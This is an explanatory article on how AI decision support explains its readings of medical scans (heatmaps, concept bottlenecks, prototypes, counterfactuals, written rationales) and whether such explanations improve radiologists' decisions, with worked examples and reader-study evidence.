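# Explanations in AI support for reading medical images: how they work and whether they improve clinicians' decisions

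## What happens when a clinician and an AI system read a scan together?

AI decision support for medical imaging is software that analyses a medical image, such as an X-ray, CT or MRI scan, and gives its answer to the clinician reading the image. The answer may be a yes or no (lung nodule present or absent), a probability, or a draft of the written report. Many systems add an explanation, which is anything shown beyond the answer that is meant to convey why the system gave it. Examples include a heatmap laid over the image, a box around one region, a similar past case, or a paragraph of reasoning. The clinician makes the final decision. In radiology, that clinician is a radiologist, a doctor who reads images for the colleagues treating the patient.

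People often conflate three questions about these explanations: whether clinicians like them, whether they reflect how the model reached its answer, and whether they lead to better decisions. A radiologist may like a heatmap that has little to do with the model's computation, and an accurate explanation may not improve her diagnosis. The effect on decisions matters most to the patient. Measuring it requires knowing how the radiologist works, at what point she sees the AI's answer, and how often she should have ignored it.

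### From image to diagnosis

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray starts with a short referral note, which might describe a smoker with a six-week cough, and an older X-ray for comparison if one is available. She searches the image until she notices something, perhaps a pale spot in the upper right lung. The spot is only a candidate at first, since a rib crossing a blood vessel can look much the same. If she judges it real, it becomes a finding, and she describes its size, how sharp its edge is, and whether it appears on the older X-ray. She then combines the finding with the patient's history to reach a diagnosis, or a short list of possible ones, and writes a report that may recommend a next step such as a CT scan. She can go wrong by never looking at the spot, by looking at it and dismissing it, or by reporting it and misjudging what it is.

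A radiologist and an AI system reading a scan together could in principle do better than either alone, because their mistakes overlap only partly. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, calls this diagnostic complementarity. It describes human errors as often perceptual or related to fatigue and distraction, and AI errors as often failures to generalise to new kinds of case or to take account of context.

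The software can sort a radiologist's worklist before she opens any scans, so that urgent cases come first. In one simulation covered by the review, this cut the average reporting delay for critical chest X-ray findings from 11.2 to 2.7 days. The gain was smaller in a real deployment, where the mean time to a report for CT scans that showed a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. In another simulation, sorting could make the longest waits longer unless the hospital added safeguards, presumably because a sick patient whom the software ranks as normal goes to the back of the queue.

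AI can also advise during the reading by marking suspicious areas, attaching a confidence score, taking measurements or comparing the scan with earlier ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software as a medical device, distinguishes products by the step they support. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers computer-assisted detection software, which directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. Software that helps characterise an abnormality is classed as computer-assisted diagnosis, and software that sorts the worklist is classed as triage, each with its own rules.

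Finally, AI can act as a second reader. This fits easily into the many breast-screening programmes that already have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations in which the AI's reading counted as the second one whenever it agreed with the first radiologist, and a second human read the rest. This reduced the number of second human readings by up to 87% while maintaining screening performance. Screening sites tried a different arrangement in routine practice. Two radiologists read as usual, the AI checked the mammograms of women they had both cleared, and an arbitrator reviewed the cases it flagged. This extra check found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women.

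An explanation matters most when the radiologist sees the AI's answer while she is still deciding. Whether she should commit to her own answer first is a separate design question.

### From marks on film to draft reports

Radiologists have tried to share this work with computers since the 1960s. *Fifty years of computer analysis in chest imaging* traces the effort to Gwilym Lodwick, a doctor from Iowa who published a paper on chest X-rays in 1963 and introduced the term "computer-aided diagnosis" in 1966. His system predicted whether a patient with lung cancer would still be alive a year later. Lodwick scored each film himself on a long list of visible features, such as the sharpness of the tumour's margin, and the computer used those scores rather than the image. Since a radiologist had recorded every input, nobody needed an explanation of what information the computer had used.

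According to *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics*, detection systems that processed the image itself emerged in the late 1980s to provide a second reading in cancer screening. In 1998 the FDA approved the first for mammography, the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, describes how it worked. A laser scanner turned the film into a digital image. One algorithm detected calcifications, defined as at least three bright spots above a set threshold, and a second detected masses, larger objects with lines radiating from the centre. The developers had trained the system on only several hundred cases, and it took about six minutes to process the four views of a standard mammogram.

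For systems of this type, the FDA required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing the marks, so that they could then look again at the highlighted places. Whether this helped is still disputed. *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* describes the evidence from mammography as mixed. Some studies found that the marks increased cancer detection, with a small rise in recalls (women called back for more tests), but other studies did not support this finding. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* reports that the early systems gave more false alarms than two radiologists reading together.

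When the software's task is to find things in a scan, a detection mark, such as a box around a region, is its answer and not quite an explanation. The same box becomes an explanation when the answer is "this patient probably has cancer" and the box shows which region contributed to that answer.

Early systems used rules and features that engineers had chosen by hand, such as the roughness of a tumour's margin. Neural networks replaced them. A deep neural network has many layers of simple computing units and learns its own features from labelled images. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection and Diagnosis in Pediatric Radiology* attributes the dominance of learning systems to this ability to improve through training. Lodwick could have listed every feature his system used, but the developers of a deep network generally cannot, which led to the demand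 for explanations.

The newest systems are vision–language models, which take in an image and produce text. They can draft a report or summarise a patient's earlier scans. As of January 2026, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* rated early drafts as clinically acceptable under constrained conditions and noted that models trained on general data often did poorly at specialised perception.

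### What an explanation is for

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, compares an unexplained AI answer to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". The doctor can accept or reject the answer but has nothing to check. An explanation should give her something to compare with her own knowledge. If the AI's answer is "nodule" and the heatmap highlights the pale spot in the upper right lung, she has a reason to look there again, but if it highlights a metal marker in the corner of the film, she has a reason to discount the answer.

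Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) hypothesize in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that experts who see an explanation will follow the AI more often when it is right and overrule it more often when it is wrong. The AI's accuracy is the same with or without the heatmap, so any benefit has to come from the experts sorting good advice from bad.

An explanation may not improve a clinician's decision, because it can simply persuade them to accept the AI's answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that an explanation is a tool for oversight, not proof that the answer is correct. A questionnaire about trust won't settle whether explanations help, because clinicians can rely on a system without trusting it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) defines reliance as the behaviour of following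 or overriding advice, and trust as an attitude towards the system. For example, a clinician who is short of time may follow a system she distrusts.

### Adherence, override and the arithmetic of the team

For a yes-or-no finding, a case can turn out in only four ways. Adherence means the clinician's final answer matches the AI's, and override means it differs.

| | AI advice is right | AI advice is wrong |
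|---|---|---|
| **Clinician adheres** | Correct decision | Wrong decision (overreliance) |
| **Clinician overrides** | Wrong decision (underreliance) | Correct decision |

Researchers also call a tendency toward overreliance "automation bias". When there are more than two possible answers, the bottom right cell can include wrong final diagnoses, because a radiologist can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

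The table records matches between clinicians' answers and the AI's, but a match does not necessarily mean the AI influenced the clinician. A radiologist who would have reported the nodule anyway still counts as adhering to the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that in experiments where people answer before seeing the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already agrees with the AI.

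Three numbers determine how accurate the pair will be. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that the clinician follows, and o the share of wrong advice that she overrides. Then

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × o

The first term counts the cases in the top left cell of the table and the second those in the bottom right. In an invented example, radiologists without an explanation follow 85% of right advice and override 60% of wrong advice. An explanation makes them more likely to follow any advice, so they follow 95% of right advice but override only 30% of wrong advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, their accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.80 without the explanation and 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82 with it. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the explanation lowers their accuracy from 0.75 to 0.69.

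| AI accuracy (p) | Team without explanation (a = 0.85, o = 0.60) | Team with explanation (a = 0.95, o = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The break-even point is p = 0.75. In general, it equals the loss in o divided by the sum of the gain in a and the loss in o, here 0.30 / (0.10 + 0.30). So whether an explanation that only raises agreement helps or harms depends on how good the AI is, even though the explanation in the example is equally persuasive in every row.

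The explanation also makes the radiologists worse at telling right advice from wrong in every row. Without it, they follow 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a gap of 45 percentage points. With it, they follow 95% and 70%, a gap of 25 points. They still score higher with the explanation when p is 0.80 or above. In the bottom row, both teams do worse than the AI would alone (0.90), and the explanation helps only because the radiologists overrule the AI less often.

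Schoeffer and colleagues work out the limiting case of a clinician who cannot tell right advice from wrong. She follows both at the same rate, and her expected accuracy rises steadily with that rate as long as the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time and she follows 70% of its advice, her expected accuracy is 58%. The most she can reach is 70%, by following all of it. But the same AI and the same 70% adherence could give any accuracy from 40% to 100%, depending on which cases a clinician overrides. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation worked as its designers intended, and adherence alone is even weaker evidence.

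Experiments have found both patterns. Senoner and colleagues gave 113 US radiologists 50 chest X-rays each, with an AI score for lung lesions, and one of the two groups also saw a heatmap. Radiologists followed right advice 72.4% of the time without the heatmap and 82.1% with it, but they overrode wrong advice 57.7% of the time without it and 50.8% with it. By the formula above, this heatmap would raise overall accuracy when p is above about 0.42, which includes any AI better than chance, though the radiologists caught fewer of the AI's errors. In the same paper's trial with factory workers inspecting electronic products, the heatmap raised both rates, from 93.5% to 98.6% for following right advice and from 86.4% to 96.9% for overriding wrong advice. An explanation that raises both rates helps whatever the AI's accuracy. One would hope for the same result in radiology, but a faint lung lesion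 is probably harder to verify than a missing component on a circuit board.

### How a reader study works

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. Researchers collect images for which a more reliable source, such as a biopsy or later follow-up, has established the correct answer. They decide what each clinician sees next to the image, then compare the clinicians' answers with the correct ones.

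FDA also recognises field tests in actual clinical conditions, but notes that these may be impractical for rare diseases because they would need too many patients. A laboratory study avoids this problem by including more diseased cases than a clinic would see, but it is somewhat less realistic because the clinical environment is hard to reproduce. According to the guidance, small details of the display can also matter, including the size, shape and number of the marks and when they appear.

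Radiologists differ a good deal from one another, so a study has to separate those differences from the effect of the software. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, says that health authorities often expect a fully crossed design with multiple readers and multiple cases. Every reader interprets every case in every condition, so researchers can compare each reader's results across conditions. The weakness of this design is that readers may remember cases, which researchers counter by leaving a gap of some weeks between sessions and varying the order. The alternative is to assign each reader at random to a single condition, as Senoner and colleagues did. No reader then sees a case twice, but the study needs more readers.

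Plain accuracy is misleading when disease is rare. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a reader who calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases detected, and specificity, the share of healthy cases cleared. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a reader who calls everybody healthy scores 50%. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. With AI assistance, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, which raised balanced accuracy from 70.5% to about 73.5%. The formula for team accuracy still works if one applies it to the diseased and healthy cases separately and averages the results. The separation also matters because a clinician may well be quicker to override a wrong "healthy" than a wrong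 "diseased".

The prostate study compared readers with and without AI, so it tested whether the assistance as a whole helped, not what any explanation contributed. Isolating the effect of an explanation requires three arms: no AI, AI advice alone (the answer without an explanation), and AI advice with an explanation. Researchers are tempted to leave out the second arm, but an experiment outside medicine shows why it matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people worked in stages on a reasoning task called RAVEN. Seeing the AI's prediction made them more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Without the prediction-only stage, the gain in accuracy would have been attributed to the explanation.

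An arm without AI also matters because it shows whether AI advice helps or harms readers. Senoner and colleagues compared radiologists given AI advice alone with radiologists given AI advice and a heatmap, which isolates the heatmap's effect. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% in the first group and 83.8% in the second. But nobody in the study read without AI, so the results don't show whether the first group did better or worse than unaided radiologists would have. If poor presentation of the AI's score had lowered that group's accuracy, part of the heatmap's benefit would have come from offsetting that harm.

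A study also needs to include enough wrong advice, in a known proportion. If the AI is right on 90% of 50 cases, each reader sees only five errors, and a single override changes her override rate by 20 percentage points. Recruiting more readers only partly solves this, because they all see the same five errors, and one unusually obvious error can skew the result. Researchers may therefore add cases on which the AI fails, or alter its output to create errors. They should then report responses to right and wrong advice separately, since overall accuracy depends partly on how many errors they included.

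A reader who knows a and o from the study can put in the p of her own hospital's system and see which effect is larger. The result is only a rough guide, because a clinician's a and o are not fixed. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people came to rely too much on highly accurate automation and too little on unreliable automation. Radiologists who notice that an AI fails in four cases out of ten will start to check it, and may check much less carefully when it fails in one out of fifty.

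## How does an AI system produce an explanation of a scan?

Suppose a man with a fever and a cough has a chest X-ray, and the AI system labels it "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.90. The image has a hazy white patch at the bottom of the right lung, where fluid has replaced air. Radiologists call this a consolidation. Next to the label, the clinician might see a heatmap, a list of findings, an older X-ray with a similar patch, an altered copy of this patient's X-ray, or a paragraph of text. Quite different computations produce these explanations.

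Most explanations of scans are local, meaning that they concern one answer about one image. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for instance which findings it associates with pneumonia. Developers can build an explanation into the model, so that the answer depends on it, or compute one afterwards for an existing model. An explanation computed afterwards is usually an approximation, and it can misdescribe the model even when the model's answer is right.

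### Heatmaps from gradients

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the model's output. In the pneumonia case, the clinician would see the X-ray with a red area over the lower right lung, fading through yellow to blue. The usual method is Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, the type of network that long dominated image analysis.

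A convolutional network passes many small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply new filters to these grids to detect more complex patterns. The final layers combine the last set of feature maps into one score per diagnosis.

Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Call them Aₖ, and let y be the score for pneumonia before the network converts it into a probability. For every cell (i, j) of every map, the software computes the gradient, which is how fast y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all Z cells of a map to get a single weight for that map:

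αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

A large positive weight means that the pattern in map k pushes the score towards pneumonia. The software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

In an invented example, a network has two feature maps with four cells each. Map 1 has high values where the lung looks hazy, and map 2 has high values where the fine blood vessels look crisp, as they do in healthy lung. The gradients for map 1 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so its weight is the average, 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.25.

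| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right lung | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Upper left lung | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower right lung | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lower left lung | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the heatmap, the lower right lung is red and the lower left is faintly coloured. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably hold evidence for some other class. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. Because of the averaging step, the heatmap uses a gradient of 0.5 for map 1 everywhere, even though the score was more sensitive to map 1 in the lower right lung, where the gradient was 0.8.

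The maps are coarse because they are computed from the last convolutional layer, which has only 14 × 14 cells in two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. They chose this layer as the best compromise because earlier layers respond to simpler patterns and later ones no longer keep track of position. If an X-ray covers 40 cm of a patient's chest, each cell is nearly 3 cm across, about the size of the largest spot that radiologists still call a nodule. Enlarging the map fills in values between neighbouring cells, which makes it look smooth but adds no information. A large consolidation will still show up in roughly the right place, but the edge of the red area does not reliably mark the edge of the disease.

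Grad-CAM is appealing because it works on a finished network and needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. An older technique, Class Activation Mapping, required developers to change the network and retrain it, which raised its error on everyday photographs by about 3 percentage points. Grad-CAM can produce a map for any label, so a clinician could ask for the "heart failure" map of the same X-ray and compare. Software can also turn the heatmap into a box, as Selvaraju and colleagues did by keeping the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drawing a rectangle around the largest connected area.

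For a finer map, developers can use integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that gives every pixel its own value. It addresses a weakness of plain gradients, which only measure the effect of a small change. If the patch is already so white that whitening it further would not raise the pneumonia score, the gradient there is close to zero, even though the patch is what produced the score. Integrated gradients therefore begins with a baseline image, usually all black, and brightens it in steps until it becomes the patient's X-ray. The software averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the difference between the pixel's final and baseline values:

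value of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the X-ray, x′ is the baseline and f is the model's output. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5% of the exact integral. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the values assigned to the pixels add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. If the model gives 0.90 for the X-ray and 0.10 for a black baseline image, the values sum to 0.80.

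The clinician would see a scatter of fine dots, densest over the patch. The choice of baseline affects what can appear. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the X-ray gets a value of zero, however the network uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This hardly matters for a white consolidation, but it could for a pneumothorax, where air has leaked around the lung and the sign of disease is a dark region.

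### Heatmaps from masking

Other methods hide parts of the image and record how the model's answer changes, without using the model's internal workings. The simplest is occlusion, which moves a blank square across the X-ray. If covering the lower right lung lowers the pneumonia score from 0.90 to 0.50, that region gets a value of 0.40. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM located a cat in much the same place as occlusion did, with a small fraction of the computation.

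LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides many combinations of patches and runs the model on each version to get a score. It then fits a much simpler model, typically a weighted sum with one weight per patch, to predict the original model's score from which patches were visible. The clinician sees the patches with the largest weights. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cautions that the result can depend on the settings.

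SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who cooperate. Suppose the man also has a fainter patch in the left lung, and the score is 0.10 with both patches hidden, 0.70 with only the right one visible, 0.50 with only the left one visible, and 0.90 with both visible. Occlusion would credit the right patch with 0.40 and the left with 0.20. That leaves 0.20 of the total rise of 0.80 unexplained, because each patch partly makes up for the other when the other is hidden. SHAP instead averages each patch's contribution over the orders in which the patches could appear. The right patch adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so it gets 0.50. The left patch gets 0.30 by the same reasoning, and the two values add up to 0.80. Twenty patches would have more than a million combinations, so the software tests a sample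 of them.

A chest X-ray with a blank square in it is unlike any image in the model's training data, so some of the change in score may occur because the image is unusual. Masking also works poorly when the answer is "no disease", because these methods work by locating something and a negative scan has nothing to locate, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out for tumours.

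Heatmaps, however they are made, show where a model responded but not why. In an example from *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), highlighting a vase in a picture is a fair explanation of the answer "this picture contains a vase", but not of the answer "the vase is Roman, not Asian". Similarly, red over the lower right lung doesn't show whether the model responded to a consolidation, a tumour or a monitoring wire lying across the chest.

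### Findings as a step towards the diagnosis

A concept-based explanation names the findings. The clinician might see "consolidation: present; opacities: present; enlarged heart: absent" and below it "pneumonia, 0.90". In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts the findings from the image, and the other predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020, *Concept Bottleneck Models*), so a clinician who disagrees with a finding can change it and see the diagnosis change.

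Koh and colleagues tested the idea on knee X-rays with a bottleneck model that used ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict a four-level grade of arthritis. The better versions were as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.42 of a grade compared with 0.44. When the researchers replaced the model's values for two findings with the correct ones, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

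Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built a version for chest X-rays with 11 findings and six possible labels. A radiologist filled in a table of which findings go with which disease. Consolidation points strongly to pneumonia. Opacities, a vaguer term for pale areas, point weakly to pneumonia but also to cancer and heart failure. The model works from disease to finding, and assumes that a finding is absent only if every possible cause has failed to produce it:

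P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × Π (1 − η)

Here η is how strongly a disease produces the finding, the product runs over the diseases the patient has, and λ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings.

This example uses invented numbers and covers only pneumonia and two findings. Suppose a quarter of the patients have pneumonia. For consolidation, let η be 0.60 and λ 0.05, so that it appears in 62% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others. For opacities, let η be 0.30 and λ 0.20, which gives 44% and 20%. If both findings are present, the probability of pneumonia is (0.25 × 0.62 × 0.44) / (0.25 × 0.62 × 0.44 + 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.20), or 90%. If the radiologist looks at the patch, decides that it is a fold of skin and switches consolidation to "absent", the probability drops to 23%. Switching off opacities instead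 would lower it only to 74%, so she can also see which finding the diagnosis depends on more.

In Rafferty and colleagues' tests, the model had an average AUROC of 0.80, against 0.68 for an ordinary network, though that network was not a strong one. (AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.) The radiologist's table also lists "infection" and "pneumonitis", meaning inflamed lung, among the findings that point to pneumonia. These are closer to conclusions than to visible signs, so an explanation such as "pneumonia, because of infection" gives a clinician little to check.

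Correcting a finding helps only if the model's value for it represents that finding. When Koh and colleagues trained a network mostly for the final grade and gave the findings little weight, putting in the correct findings made the predicted grade slightly less accurate. Even in well-trained models, the benefit varies a lot. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), correcting every wrong finding raised the AUROC by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for breast masses. These experiments used the correct findings, which a radiologist doesn't have, so she may leave a wrong finding alone or change a right one.

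Labeling the training images takes the most work, because someone has to record the findings as well as the diagnosis. Rafferty and colleagues avoided much of this work by using lists of phrases to extract findings from 40,083 existing radiology reports, but the resulting labels miss whatever the reports left out.

Developers who already have an ordinary network can look for findings inside it instead. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes one way to do this, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The method starts with a set of X-rays that show consolidation and a set that don't. It finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, then counts how often a step in that direction raises the pneumonia score. This gives a global explanation, such as "consolidation raises the score in 85% of pneumonia cases", but doesn't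 tell the clinician how the network scored a particular patient. The finding may also be hard to recover from an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the knee findings out of one, the error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 in the bottleneck models.

### Comparison with learned prototypes

A prototype network compares parts of the new image with parts of training images and bases its answer on how similar they are. In the pneumonia case, the clinician would see the patch in this man's lung beside a patch from an earlier patient's X-ray, with a similarity score and the words "typical of consolidation".

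The best worked-out medical case is IAIA-BL, which Barnett and colleagues at Duke University built for breast masses on mammograms. Its prototypes represent three types of margin. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined and usually harmless, an indistinct one is fuzzy, and a spiculated one has lines radiating from it, which suggests cancer. The software converts the area around a mass into a 14 × 14 grid, with 512 numbers describing each cell. A prototype is also a set of 512 numbers, taken from one cell of a training image so that the system can display it. For each cell, the software computes the squared distance d to the prototype and turns it into a similarity:

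s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 10 scores 0.1, so only close matches count for much. The software averages the nine most similar cells to get one score per prototype. A weighted sum of these scores gives a value for each margin type, and a second weighted sum gives the malignancy score:

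malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

Anyone can trace the malignancy score back to a margin type, and from there to a pair of image patches. The final model's 11 prototypes also serve as a global explanation, since a radiologist can inspect them all before the system is used on patients and remove any that make no medical sense. Users still have to trust that a small distance d between two patches, measured across 512 numbers, means that their margins are similar. The patches may not look alike to a radiologist, or they may look alike for reasons other than the margin.

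Barnett and colleagues first tried an off-the-shelf prototype network, which was accurate on the validation images but relied on regions unrelated to the margin. They then had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and penalised the network in training for matching prototypes anywhere else. Afterwards, 94% of the most strongly highlighted pixels lay within the mass, compared with 51% for the off-the-shelf version and 45% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. These figures measure agreement with a radiologist about where to look. They do not measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output.

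IAIA-BL classified margins about as well as an ordinary network (AUROC 0.95 for both). It was somewhat worse at predicting cancer, scoring 0.84 against the ordinary network's 0.87, while radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer reached 0.91. With about 75 test images, the difference between the two networks could easily be due to chance. The task was also narrower than the clinical one, because a radiologist had already located every mass and the researchers excluded 579 of the 1,136 masses in their collection because other tissue partly hid their margins.

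### Similar cases and altered images

A system can also show whole earlier cases. Radiologists already look up old scans when a case is difficult, but hospital archives usually let them search only by patient or keyword. *A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation* (2025) describes content-based image retrieval, which uses the image itself as the query. A network converts the new X-ray and every archived one into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The software then finds the archived X-rays whose numbers are closest to those of the new one. The clinician might see three of them, two from patients with pneumonia and one from a patient whose white patch turned out to be a tumour.

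Chest X-rays look much alike, so comparing whole images can match patients by build rather than by disease. *CheXtriev* (2026) therefore compares them by anatomical region. The system in *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) combines embeddings of the images with embeddings of their reports, which made retrieval much better than using image embeddings alone. It then drafts a conclusion for the new report that cites the cases it found.

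Unlike prototypes, retrieved cases may have played no part in the AI's answer. A hospital could attach a retrieval tool to a pneumonia detector from another company, and the three old X-rays it retrieved would not explain how the detector works. The X-rays could still help the clinician, particularly the one showing a tumour. A tool that retrieved only cases matching the AI's label would leave that X-ray out.

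A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the patient's own image that would have changed the model's answer. The clinician would see the man's original X-ray and a version with the patch removed, which lowers the pneumonia score to, say, 0.12. For a negative answer, the altered image instead adds features that would have made the answer positive.

According to *CounterFlow* (2026), the altered image must be close to the original, be plausible, and change the prediction. Plausibility is the hardest to achieve, because faint noise that no human can see can easily flip a network's answer, and such an image explains nothing to a clinician. Many recent methods therefore use a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into realistic images. One such method, DiME, adds noise to the original and uses the generator to remove it, while the classifier's gradient steers the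 result towards the other answer. It repeats this until the answer flips. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) combines a generator with a concept bottleneck to give the user more control. The user switches off a named concept, and the software changes only the regions that matter for it.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes RadCF, a generator that changes a patient's attributes rather than a classifier's prediction. It can show, for example, how the same person's X-ray would look without an effusion, which is fluid around the lung. To do this, RadCF first runs in reverse, converting the X-ray into a code for everything that the patient's age, sex, effusion status and camera position don't account for, such as the shape of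 the ribs. The user then changes "effusion" to "no effusion", and RadCF rebuilds the image from the same code. Researchers can feed such images to a diagnostic model to find shortcuts. If the predicted disease changes when only the camera position has changed, the model has been relying on camera position, which is not a sign of disease.

There is no real X-ray of the patient with the requested change, so the generated image can only be checked indirectly. One check is whether changing a feature and then changing it back restores the original image. Another is whether separate classifiers detect a change in the intended feature and no others. When RadCF altered the camera position, the classifiers detected the new position in 99.6% of images but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of that shortfall may come from classifier errors, but a clinician comparing the two X-rays still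 can't be sure that the requested change is the only one.

### Explanations in words

A written explanation is a rationale in ordinary language. For the pneumonia case it might read: "There is a patchy white area in the lower right lung with air-filled airways visible inside it. The heart is of normal size. These findings suggest pneumonia." A vision–language model produces this the same way it produces any other text. One part of the model converts the X-ray into numbers. A language model then uses those numbers and the user's question to generate the text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Each piece depends on the image and on all the text so far.

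If the model writes "pneumonia" first and the reasons afterwards, those reasons can't have influenced the answer. In a chain-of-thought explanation, the reasons come first and can affect the answer, but they may not reflect how the model reached it. The model still has the whole image available when it writes the final word, so it could have reached "pneumonia" from the image, or even from the question alone, without using the steps it wrote down. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

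Models learn this style from examples, which often come from another model that was given the answer. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave a model an X-ray, a question and the correct answer, and asked for a long reasoning trace that would read like a radiologist's internal monologue. The prompts in *CheXPO* (2025) supply the question, the answer and the reported findings, and instruct the model to begin with the answer and then explain it. A system trained on such text learns to imitate justifications of correct answers without learning from a record of anyone working out the case, and it may justify a wrong answer just as fluently.

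Developers can make the text easier to check by requiring the model to name specific visible signs. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to record a finding as present only if it can name a visible sign, such as air-filled airways inside a white area, and as absent otherwise. A radiologist can then look for that sign on the scan, though the model can name one that isn't there.

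Grounded reports also tie each sentence to a place in the image. In an example from *CURE* (2026), the sentence "Slight residual atelectasis in the right pulmonary base" (a small area of collapsed lung) comes with the numbers 0.29, 0.66, 0.18 and 0.20, which describe a box centred 29% of the way across the image and 66% of the way down, covering 18% of its width and 20% of its height. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates words, and the software draws the box. The clinician can click on a sentence to see the region it refers to.

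The boxes can also come from a second model. Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025), in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, built MedGrounder, which reads a finished report and assigns each sentence to no region, one region or several. Most earlier systems returned exactly one box for every phrase, which makes no sense for "no effusion" and is incomplete for pneumonia in both lungs. Developers can attach MedGrounder to an existing report generator without retraining the generator. But the box shows where MedGrounder locates the finding, and the generator may have based the sentence on something else.

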